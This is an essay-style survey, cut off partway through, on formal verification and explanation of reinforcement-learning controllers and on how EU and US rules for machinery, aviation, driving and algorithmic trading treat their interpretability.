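# Formal Methods for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems

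## Learned policies, formal methods and what it means to explain a decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose one action after another. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, robot hands that turn a Rubik's cube, and systems for finance. In most recent work the trained agent is a neural network, which computes an action from a description of the situation through a long chain of arithmetic that doesn't show why the action was chosen. Formal methods are older techniques from computer science for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. Applied to a trained controller, they can prove that it never takes a specified dangerous action. They can also produce explanations of the actions it does take, with a mathematical guarantee for each explanation. Both uses matter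 most in safety-critical systems, where a wrong decision can injure people or destroy equipment.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The rule that picks the action in each state is the agent's policy. The standard mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, an MDP consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a set A(s) of actions available in each state s, and a transition function P that gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so nobody needs to keep track of the history (this is the Markov property). For training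 one adds a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If the agent knew P and R, it could compute such a policy directly. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning is difficult because the agent knows neither and has to find out by acting. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or an estimate of how good each action is in each state.

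In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Its inputs were seven laser distance readings, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. At each step it received a reward of three times the distance it had gained on the target, minus 0.001 for the time spent, with a final +1 for arriving or −1 for hitting something. Textbook accounts often assume that the agent observes the full state, a simplification that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, makes explicit, but the Turtlebot senses only what is near it. The reward also penalizes collisions without forbidding them, so training trades off the penalty against the other rewards the robot could receive.

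### The cart example

A factory cart approaching an obstacle is enough to show these parts at work. The cart is d cells from a stopped obstacle and moves at a speed v of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, so its state is the pair (d, v). It has two actions. "Keep" leaves v unchanged. "Brake" lowers v by 1 with probability 0.9 and fails otherwise, leaving v as it was. The cart then advances v cells, and it collides if d reaches 0 or less. Its policy is this:

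| Speed v | Distance d | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 or more | keep |
| 2 | 5 or less | brake |
| 1 | 3 or more | keep |
| 1 | 2 or less | brake |
| 0 | any | keep |

Suppose the cart starts seven cells from the obstacle at speed 2. It keeps its speed until d = 5, then brakes. If the brake works, the cart slows to speed 1 and rolls through d = 4 and d = 3 to d = 2, where it brakes again. If the brake works again, the cart stops there, two cells short of the obstacle. If the first brake fails, the cart reaches d = 3 still at speed 2 and brakes again.

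Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions from the MDP, leaving only states and transition probabilities. This is the induced Markov chain. From (5, 2), the cart goes to (4, 1) with probability 0.9 and to (3, 2) with probability 0.1, and every other state has a similar list of successors.

### Why a neural policy is hard to read

The cart's table is easy to read, but the Turtlebot's policies are harder to follow, even though they are very small by the standards of the field. Each is a network with nine inputs, two layers of sixteen neurons, and three outputs: "forward", "left" and "right". Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, and the two middle layers replace any negative result with zero. Each network has 448 weights. Training adjusts them all together to raise the reward, and no single weight has to represent "there is a wall on the left". To find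 out how the network responds to a wall on the left, one has to give it inputs that describe such a wall and compute the output.

A learned policy can be hard to understand more because of how it is represented than because of what it does. A neural network could encode the cart's policy and choose the same action as the table in every state, but a person who had only its weights would not see that braking begins at five cells.

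### Formal methods

Goodall and colleagues follow Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen (2008) in defining formal methods as "the applied mathematics for modeling and analyzing ICT systems", which aims to establish correctness rigorously. The three main tools for learned policies are temporal logic specifications, model checking and neural network verification.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a system that acts over time, the specification language must be able to express time. Temporal logic combines yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the cart has collided", using "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Some temporal logics also handle probabilities or deadlines. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example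 of an office robot that must keep revisiting each of two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must at some point visit the break room. These requirements fit into one line of symbols. For the cart, two natural specifications are "always not collided" and "eventually v = 0". A proof covers only what is written in the specification, so a cart that stopped a hundred cells early could still be proved to satisfy both.

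Model checking explores every possible execution of a system model to check whether it satisfies a specification. It either confirms that all executions satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample trace, which is a sequence of states that violates it. For the cart at (5, 2) and the specification "always not collided", a model checker would return a trace in which the brake fails twice, taking the cart first to (3, 2) and then to (1, 2). Even if the brake then works, the cart still has speed 1 and hits the obstacle. The two failures together have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such traces and returns the total instead of a yes or no.

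Neural network verification examines the controller's internals. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, write a query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where N is the network, P a condition on its input and Q a condition on its output. The verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if some input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q, and UNSAT if there is no such input. Q usually describes unwanted behaviour, so UNSAT means that no input satisfying P produces that behaviour. Amir and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs and one output. To check whether the output always stays below 7, they let P admit every input and set Q to "the output is at least 7". The verifier returns SAT with the input (0, 2), for which the network computes 22, so the property does not hold. The annual competition for such tools follows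 the same convention. In the files that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification defines a counterexample, and the property holds if no input fits the definition.

For a network that held the cart's policy, one query would have P as "v = 2 and d is between 1 and 5" and Q as "the network picks keep". A person could test every state in this example, but laser readings are real numbers, so testing can't cover them all. Amir and colleagues compared their verifier with a gradient attack, which follows the slopes of the network's output to search for a bad input. The verifier found 2,126 collision violations and the attack found 1,421. An attack that finds no violations also doesn't prove that there are none. Verification can require a lot of computation, however. The problem is NP-complete,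 and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

Model checking and network verification also establish different things. An UNSAT answer to the cart query would prove that the network always brakes at speed 2 when the obstacle is five cells away or nearer. The cart would still sometimes crash, because the brake fails one time in ten.

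### Proof, explanation and understanding

Proving that a policy is safe is different from knowing why it acts as it does, and both are different from people understanding it. These claims are easy to confuse, and some of the literature confuses them. Glanois and colleagues write that verification, among other things, "can only be ensured with more transparent systems", but it is possible to prove properties of a network without first being able to read it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, start from a definition of explainability that combines an accurate description of the model with a presentation that users can understand. On that definition, an explanation that no user understood would not count as an explanation, so explanations would work by definition.

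Proof, explanation and understanding should be distinguished, because each can occur without the others. A proof shows that a policy satisfies a specification. An explanation is something given to a person to show why the policy took a decision, such as a set of inputs, a decision tree or a trace. It is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the deployed policy does. Understanding belongs to the person, and is usually tested by prediction. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether a user who is given a state s and an explanation E can pick out the action π(s) that the policy π will take. Users can be tested on the agent's goal in the same way.

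The Turtlebot supplies a proof without an explanation. Amir and colleagues trained 780 policies, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so that nothing obvious distinguished them. They then put six queries to a verifier about each one. Three concerned collisions: is there a sensor reading in which an obstacle stands just ahead, some other direction is free, and the robot drives forward all the same? For 752 of the 780 policies there was such a reading for at least one kind of collision. The other three queries concerned endless turning on the spot, and only two policies passed all six. For those two there is now a proof, within the conditions of the queries, and still no account of why either of them turns left when it does. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the reason: properties of this kind constrain the relation between input and output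 and leave out how the network arrives at its answer. The two survivors even behave differently. One of them will not move forward unless an obstacle ahead is twice as far away as the other requires. The same six proofs hold for both, so the proofs cannot be what explains either. (They also tell against the remark of Glanois and colleagues, at least for networks this small.)

An experiment by Towers and colleagues shows that people can see an explanation of an agent's decisions and still misjudge its goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the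 agent's behaviour after a similar moment in its training, and 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, mostly because negative rewards revealed the agent that was trying to die. They were right 28.7% of the time with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the action. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were often overconfident, and their self-rated understanding of an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The participants were crowdworkers who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey, and engineers with more time might do better. None of the participants had a proof of safety, and no such proof could exist for the agent that had learned to lose lives.

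In robotics, people often understand what a robot is doing without an explanation or a proof. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on robots that move predictably or whose movements make their intention plain. Such robots need not be proven safe, since even a cart that never brakes is easy to predict. The line between this kind of behaviour and explanation is thin. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) treats demonstrations, selected and ordered to grow gradually harder, as a style of explanation, and it seems right that choosing what to show in order to teach turns behaviour into explanation. Watching an agent also does not guarantee understanding. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted an agent's action at successive decision points, and their accuracy varied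 without any sign of learning.

The distinction is useful in designing experiments. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The first prediction measures what a participant already understands, so only the difference between the two can be attributed to the explanation.

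### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One can either build a policy that people can read, as with the cart's table, or leave it unreadable and produce explanations of it after training. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" only for the first, a passive quality of the model, and "explainability" for the second, an active operation on a finished model, though they concede that the field has no agreed vocabulary. Elsewhere, "interpretability" commonly has a broader meaning, the degree to which a person can understand and predict a system's decisions, by whatever means.

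A model's type does not by itself make it readable. Glanois and colleagues discuss a test called simulatability, which asks whether a person could work through the model by hand. A small decision tree passes, and a neural network with only a few hidden neurons may too, but a very deep tree fails. A related test, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense by itself. A formula over obscure, highly engineered inputs fails that test, however short it is. Readability also depends on the reader, since an engineer, a legislator and a machine operator will not find the same things clear.

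*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by whether they target a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Saulières describes two ways to explain a whole policy. Researchers can train a readable policy directly, or they can train a surrogate, a readable model such as a decision tree that imitates the unreadable policy. The choice matters for safety because what a person learns from a surrogate holds for the controller only as far as the two agree, while a readable policy that runs the system is itself the controller. Surrogates that agree more closely with the controller tend to be harder to read. In one experiment that Saulières reports, decision trees imitated a neural agent in a Mario game, and deeper trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to interpret.

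A readable policy is often easier to verify with formal methods, and when a policy is unreadable, a verifier can check an explanation of it. Bassan and colleagues argue that most methods for explaining networks are heuristic, meaning that nothing guarantees the explanation is correct. They instead state the explanation as a claim precise enough to prove, for instance that certain inputs, held at their observed values, force the action whatever the other inputs are. Such a proof shows that the explanation is correct but not that the action was safe, so even a policy that drives into walls can have proven explanations for doing so.

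### Why a sequence of decisions needs more

Much of the work on explaining neural networks began with classifiers, which give one answer for one input. A typical explanation identifies which features of the input mattered. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations also began with classifiers and do not carry over directly to learned policies in changing environments.

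A policy's actions change its later inputs, so a sequence of actions can be faulty even when no single step is. For example, some policies for the Turtlebot robot turn left in certain positions, and the new view makes them turn right, which restores the old view. Because the policy is deterministic, the robot then keeps turning back and forth forever. Each turn can look reasonable by itself, so even a faithful explanation of the left turn alone would not reveal the problem. Amir and colleagues found that all 260 policies they trained with the DDQN algorithm could fall into this loop, as could 145 of the 260 they trained with Reinforce. In one simulated case, placing an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left changed the inputs enough to free it.

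Specifications therefore have to span several steps, as *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses. The verifier then has to consider several consecutive runs of the network, which is much like verifying a far larger one. It also needs a description of how one input leads to the next. This was fairly easy to provide for the Turtlebot, which turns by exactly the angle between neighbouring laser beams, so after a right turn six of the seven readings are old ones shifted by one place. Even so, queries about a full circle of twelve turns usually ran for hours, while queries about a single step usually finished within seconds.

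The reason for an action may also lie in what comes after it. Baier and colleagues raise this as an objection to applying feature attribution to policies. Feature attribution may reveal which inputs influenced an action, but it does not show how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. People seem to want this information. In the user study of *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants compared pairs of explanations and preferred those that addressed the policy as a whole over those about the next action. However, the example was so simple that the right next action was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed unnecessary.

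The cart brakes at d = 5 and v = 2 so that no single brake failure can cause a crash. If it kept its speed, it would reach d = 3 unharmed and could still avoid a collision if its brake worked there. But a single failure at that point would put it at d = 1, where nothing can prevent the collision. An attribution method would correctly report that both inputs mattered, since the cart would have kept its speed at d = 6 or at v = 1, but it would not show that the cart brakes to guard against a brake failure.

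## What manufacturing, navigation and trading require of a learned controller

Wang, Qian and Boyle (2024) claim in *Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Formal Interpretability* that the difficulty of understanding learned decisions "poses a significant barrier" to reinforcement learning in safety-critical domains such as advanced manufacturing, autonomous navigation and financial trading. They add that legal mandates make it especially important to interpret decisions in self-driving vehicles, aerospace and high-frequency trading (in which computers send orders within fractions of a second).

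Manufacturing, navigation and trading could require an interpretable controller for two reasons. The law might require explanations that nobody can give for a neural network, or firms might refuse to run a policy they cannot interpret, regardless of the law. Legal texts are enough to check the first possibility, but checking the second requires testimony from people who run plants, aircraft or trading desks, or at least one example of a controller that was rejected because it could not be interpreted.

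Wang and colleagues offer one citation per domain and name no case in which opacity kept a learned controller out of use. For manufacturing they cite Napoleone and colleagues (2020), a review of the cyber-physical systems (machines tied to sensors and software) expected in future factories. For navigation they cite Fernández-Llorca and Gómez (2023), on requirements for trustworthy AI in autonomous driving. For trading they cite McNamara (2016), a law-journal article on the law and ethics of high-frequency trading. None of these titles suggests a study of reinforcement learning in use or of why firms decline to use it, though the titles alone can't establish what the works contain. McNamara's article also came out a year before the press reported the first large bank using reinforcement learning to execute orders. The citations make it plausible that these industries care about trust and accountability,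 but other evidence is needed to determine whether opacity is what keeps them from using learned controllers.

### Which controllers the AI Act reaches

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also do so under Article 6(2) if it serves one of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

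The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. These provisions do not require a reason for every action. A manual that stated how often a factory's cart misjudges a distance, and explained how to read the cart's display, would help meet Article 13, even if nobody could say why the network braked at five cells on a particular occasion.

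Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring that people understand the system. Those who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The first two abilities depend on what the overseer knows, while the others depend on controls that work just as well on an opaque system. Other articles require testing for accuracy and robustness, as well as automatic logging.

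In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and reach of these duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legislators said they delayed the duties because standards and national authorities were late, and warned that keeping the earlier date would significantly increase costs.

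The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already included civil aviation and road vehicles. For a high-risk system in a Section B product, only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 apply. Algorithmic trading is in neither Annex I nor Annex III, whose financial entries concern people's creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act's duties of transparency and oversight, in Articles 13 and 14, therefore do not apply directly to most of the controllers that Wang and colleagues have in mind. Exceptions include a learned safety component in a lift or in pressure equipment, which can still fall under Section A, and one that helps to manage road traffic, which falls under Annex III.

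Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure such as road traffic. A worker hit by a cart cannot invoke this right, although someone refused a loan may be able to.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system used only for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that chose the order of the cart's deliveries would usually not be a safety component, but the braking policy would be one if the cart had no other protection against collisions.

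### Manufacturing

The main European law for factory equipment is the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. Annex III of the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains the health and safety requirements. Several of them address machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The table lists the requirements that matter most for a learned controller, with an example of what each could mean for the cart.

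| Duty | Operative words | What it could mean for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" | A display tells workers nearby that the cart is about to brake for an obstacle |
| Test | "possible for the user, where applicable, to test the safety functions" | The factory can put a dummy on the track and watch the cart stop |
| Log | "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" | The cart stores the distance, the speed and the action it took |
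| Limit | no "actions beyond its defined task and movement space" | The cart cannot leave its track |
| Correct | "possible at all times to correct the machinery" | Engineers can replace a faulty policy |
| Stop | not "prevented from stopping if the stop command has already been given" | The policy cannot choose "keep" against the stop button |

The word "why" makes the first row the clearest duty to explain a machine's actions in any of the three domains. But the Regulation lists this duty under "Ergonomics", among principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, next to rules on posture and elbow room. The duty applies "where relevant" and concerns what the machine is about to do. The requirements for control systems, which cover faults and errors in the machine's logic, do not mention reasons. The Regulation's general order of priority also puts informing users last.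 A manufacturer must first design hazards out, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then inform users of the risks left over.

The Regulation also relaxes any requirement whose objective a manufacturer cannot meet with the state of the art, and the machine must then approach that objective as far as possible. A manufacturer could argue that giving faithful reasons for a neural network's actions is beyond the state of the art. It could also satisfy a lenient inspector with a hand-written message, such as "obstacle ahead, braking", that appears whenever the network brakes. The message would be comprehensible, as the provision requires, but might have little to do with the inputs that caused the network to brake.

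The manufacturer must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions. This data must be retained for a year, but "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A separate log of safety-software versions must run for five years. It is unclear how much of the decision-making process the first log must cover. For the cart, a record of distance, speed and action would let an investigator replay every decision through a copy of the network, but it would not show why the network made those decisions.

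It is also unclear what counts as "self-evolving", a term missing from the Regulation's main list of definitions. A policy that keeps learning in the factory is plainly covered, but one that the manufacturer trains in a simulator and then freezes is covered only if the training itself counts as evolution. The answer affects cost, because the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for six categories of equipment, including vehicle lifts, guards for transmission devices, and safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. Freezing the policy is safer in either case, because the Regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made during a learning phase.

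The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act but obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. By 2 August 2028, Annex III of that regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include transparency and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The substance of Article 13 of the AI Act will therefore apply to the cart, in wording left to the Commission.

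Manufacturers usually show that a control system is safe enough by following functional-safety standards, chiefly IEC 61508 and, for machinery, ISO 13849. These standards limit how often a safety function may fail. For functions in continuous use, the lowest of the four levels in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation, and the highest allows fewer than one per 100 million. The cart's brake fails one time in ten. If the cart braked once an hour, its failure rate would be 10,000 times the limit for the lowest level, and explaining the policy would not bring the brake within that limit.

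Under these standards, opacity causes trouble mainly for the assessor. Engineers are supposed to trace each safety requirement through the design to particular pieces of software and the tests that cover them. In a network like the Turtlebot's, no particular weight makes the robot stop at walls, so that requirement can't be traced to a specific part of the network. IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. Engineers often avoid the problem by keeping the learned policy out of the safety function. A conventional laser scanner, certified in the usual way, cuts the cart's power when something comes too close, and the network controls everything else.

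In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column at a working plant for 35 days. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not handle the task. ENEOS Materials, the plant's later owner, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The case is evidence against the claim that opacity keeps such controllers out of manufacturing. It is weaker evidence about deep networks, because Yokogawa's algorithm does not use one to represent the policy and was designed to learn from few trials.

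In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, a master's thesis written at Ericsson, Iucci (2021) calls the lack of transparency one of the main limitations of reinforcement learning, a problem Wang and colleagues do not name. He worked on a controller that lowers the risk of collisions between robots and people in a simulated warehouse. To explain its choices, he split the reward into five types, each tied to an aspect of the situation or the robot's motion, such as its speed or distance from an obstacle, so that a user could see which types had favoured an action. He used a second technique to answer questions about the policy in plain English.

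In his thesis, Iucci reports that explanations helped to find weaknesses in the robot's policy, and he recommends them for debugging. However, anyone watching the robot could have seen the most obvious fault without an explanation. The earlier version of the controller kept slowing the robot down, which made it safe but inefficient. Iucci gives opacity as the motive for his work, which suggests that engineers at one company thought the problem worth a thesis, but he does not report that a warehouse refused the robot.

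### Navigation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanation as a topic in its own right. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities sorts AI systems by their relation to the human user (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system takes decisions or actions of its own under human oversight. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned policy that only suggested a new heading to a pilot would be at Level 1, but the same network would be at Level 3 if it flew the aircraft alone.

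The paper's main statement on explanation is that "the level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context". Users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand the system's purpose, assumptions, limits and outputs. EASA's earlier guidance separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot or controller needs during operations. This distinction is useful because an investigator can spend a week studying a proof that certain inputs determined an action, while a pilot may have only seconds to understand an explanation.

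EASA mostly expects other kinds of evidence. Under "AI assurance" it lists verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring, version control, and data that represent the conditions of use. For the human role it lists training, alerts, override and recovery, and it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The amount of evidence should grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. EASA accepts that a software tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. On that principle, a route planner could be opaque if a separate program checked every route before an aircraft flew it.

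EASA also describes a difficulty similar to the one in factories. Engineers conventionally break the requirements for an aircraft down into requirements for each part, but the behaviour of a trained system "may be difficult to describe fully" in this way. EASA's answer to this assurance challenge is to examine the data and the learning process as well as the finished model.

The aviation rules for reinforcement learning are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and eventually to allow AI in further parts of aviation. The Omnibus strengthens the proposal's legal basis by requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in several more areas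 of aviation. This wording is looser than the wording for machinery, where the new rules must ensure that the requirements "are reflected".

EASA's technical guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until June 2026, when the agency opened a ten-week consultation on the third issue of its concept paper on AI. The new issue also adds symbolic AI and Level 3. Until then, a company that wanted to certify a learned flight controller in Europe had no agency guidance written for its technique, even if anyone could read the controller's policy. The US Federal Aviation Administration has worked in the opposite order, learning from individual applications before it settles general guidance.

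Researchers in Britain are testing a learned agent for air traffic control in *Project Bluebird*, a collaboration between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs the country's en-route air traffic service. The teaching case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the project's digital twin, a probabilistic simulation of the London Area Control Centre that draws on data from more than 20 million flights. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent in this simulation to manage aircraft in the high-altitude phase of flight. The case study's assurance goal is explainability, which is good evidence that people who know air traffic control think they would have to provide explanations. It doesn't show that a lack of explanation is what keeps the agent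 in a simulator, since any untested controller of airliners would have to start there.

Many countries apply UN Regulation No. 157 to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must ask the driver to take over in good time and bring the car to a safe state if the driver fails to respond. A recorder stores when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer has to document the system for the approval authority and pass tests on a track and on the road. Nobody has to explain to the driver why the car changed speed, and the driver can obey a request to take over without knowing its cause.

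Learned policies have also navigated outside simulators. Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere and steered them by moving them up and down between winds. In 2020 its engineers and Google researchers reported that a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning had flown balloons over the Pacific in a 39-day controlled experiment and had stayed near its target better than Loon's previous controller. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on real quadrotors. Balloons and small drones endanger few people, so these cases show that operators will fly an opaque policy when the stakes are low, but not whether they would use one in an airliner or a car.

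### Trading

A trading firm can use reinforcement learning to decide what to buy, or to execute an order that someone else has decided on. It is better suited to execution. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. Selling them all at once would push the price down, but selling slowly risks a fall in the market before they are all sold. The state is the number of shares left, the time left and the current offers in the market. The action is the size and price of the next order, and the reward is the price obtained, compared with a benchmark such as the day's average.

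In the European Union, the financial-markets directive MiFID II and RTS 6, a technical regulation under it, govern trading algorithms. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from the live market. It must then deploy the algorithm under preset limits, such as limits on the value of its orders and the number of venues. Automatic controls must block orders whose price or size is out of range. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a "kill" function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. High-frequency trading firms must keep detailed records of their orders for five years.

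One provision requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate, and another lets a supervisor require the firm to describe its strategies, trading limits and controls. Neither requires the firm to explain individual orders. A compliance officer who knew the agent's reward, inputs and limits could reasonably claim a general understanding without being able to say why the agent sold 300 shares at 10:02 and none at 10:03. A strict supervisor might disagree, since "how it operates" could include how the algorithm responds to unusual markets, which nobody can determine by inspecting a network's weights.

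The American counterpart, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5), is narrower. It applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must keep risk controls under their direct and exclusive control, block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous, and review the controls every year. The rule applies regardless of how the orders are generated, so a broker can comply without knowing anything about the algorithm behind them.

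The Commission first enforced this rule over an accident that involved no machine learning. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, deployed new software incorrectly and reactivated an old function on one of its servers. In 45 minutes its system sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars. Engineers could read the code, and did so afterwards, but the firm had no control that compared the orders going out with the orders it was supposed to fill.

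Banks have said publicly that they use reinforcement learning to execute trades. JPMorgan's system, LOXM, became public in 2017, and the Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden in 2020. The banks' descriptions are partly advertising and do not show how well the systems trade or how much freedom they have within their limits. They are still enough to contradict the strong claim that opacity keeps reinforcement learning out of trading altogether.

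In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, often because another company built it, while 34% reported a complete understanding. The survey covered banks, insurers and other financial firms and every kind of AI, so it provides little evidence about trading agents in particular.

### Other obstacles

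Verification researchers explain the slow spread of learned controllers differently. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour "remains a major barrier to deployment". They are concerned about failures that testing misses, either because the conditions are rare or because small errors build up over a long run. Even a controller that is not opaque, such as a decision tree with ten thousand branches, could have the same rare failures, although they might be easier to find in a tree.

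The field cannot yet supply these guarantees for large systems. According to Marzari and colleagues, the mature tools still check one decision at a time, and methods that cover many steps rely on approximations that grow coarser as the horizon lengthens. Researchers have demonstrated shields, which block unsafe actions while the system runs, mainly on problems with small, discrete state spaces. A certifier could not currently get a proof that a learned pilot never loses separation from other aircraft, even if the pilot's decisions could be explained well.

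These diagnoses come from researchers with an interest in them. Wang and colleagues and Iucci, who offer methods for interpreting policies, identify opacity as the problem, while Marzari and colleagues, who survey methods for verifying policies, identify missing guarantees. Each group may be right about part of the problem, but neither surveyed firms or compared rejected controllers with accepted ones, so their diagnoses should count as informed opinion.

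The gap between simulation and reality is an obstacle for learned controllers. An agent that learns by trial and error will make errors, so it cannot be trained with passengers on board or workers nearby. Iucci's robots learned in a simulated warehouse, and the Bluebird agent learned in simulated airspace. A policy may exploit some detail of the simulator that the real world lacks, or meet situations that the simulator never produced. EASA warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in the operating context, in data quality or in the model itself. An explanation could help an engineer notice that a policy depends on a quirk of the simulator, but showing that the policy works without it would require slow and expensive trials in the real environment.

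A manufacturer that puts a learned policy in charge of a safety function may also have to pay for a third-party assessment, for logs and monitoring over the machine's life, and for a new assessment when it retrains the network. A conventional controller avoids much of this cost and may work equally well for a cart on a fixed track. The learned policy has to perform well enough to justify the extra cost, as it did at the chemical plant, where the alternative was an operator turning valves by hand.

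## The argument that deployment requires interpretability

Loon flew balloons with a neural policy that nobody could read, and banks execute trades with reinforcement learning. That firms do such things does not settle whether they should, especially where a failure could kill someone. Researchers who think that safety-critical systems need interpretable policies usually assert it without giving the steps. The argument needs at least four premises:

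1. Learned policies are opaque: people cannot tell from the policy why it acts as it does.
2. A safety-critical system is fit for use only if people can foresee its failures, catch them in time or account for them afterwards.
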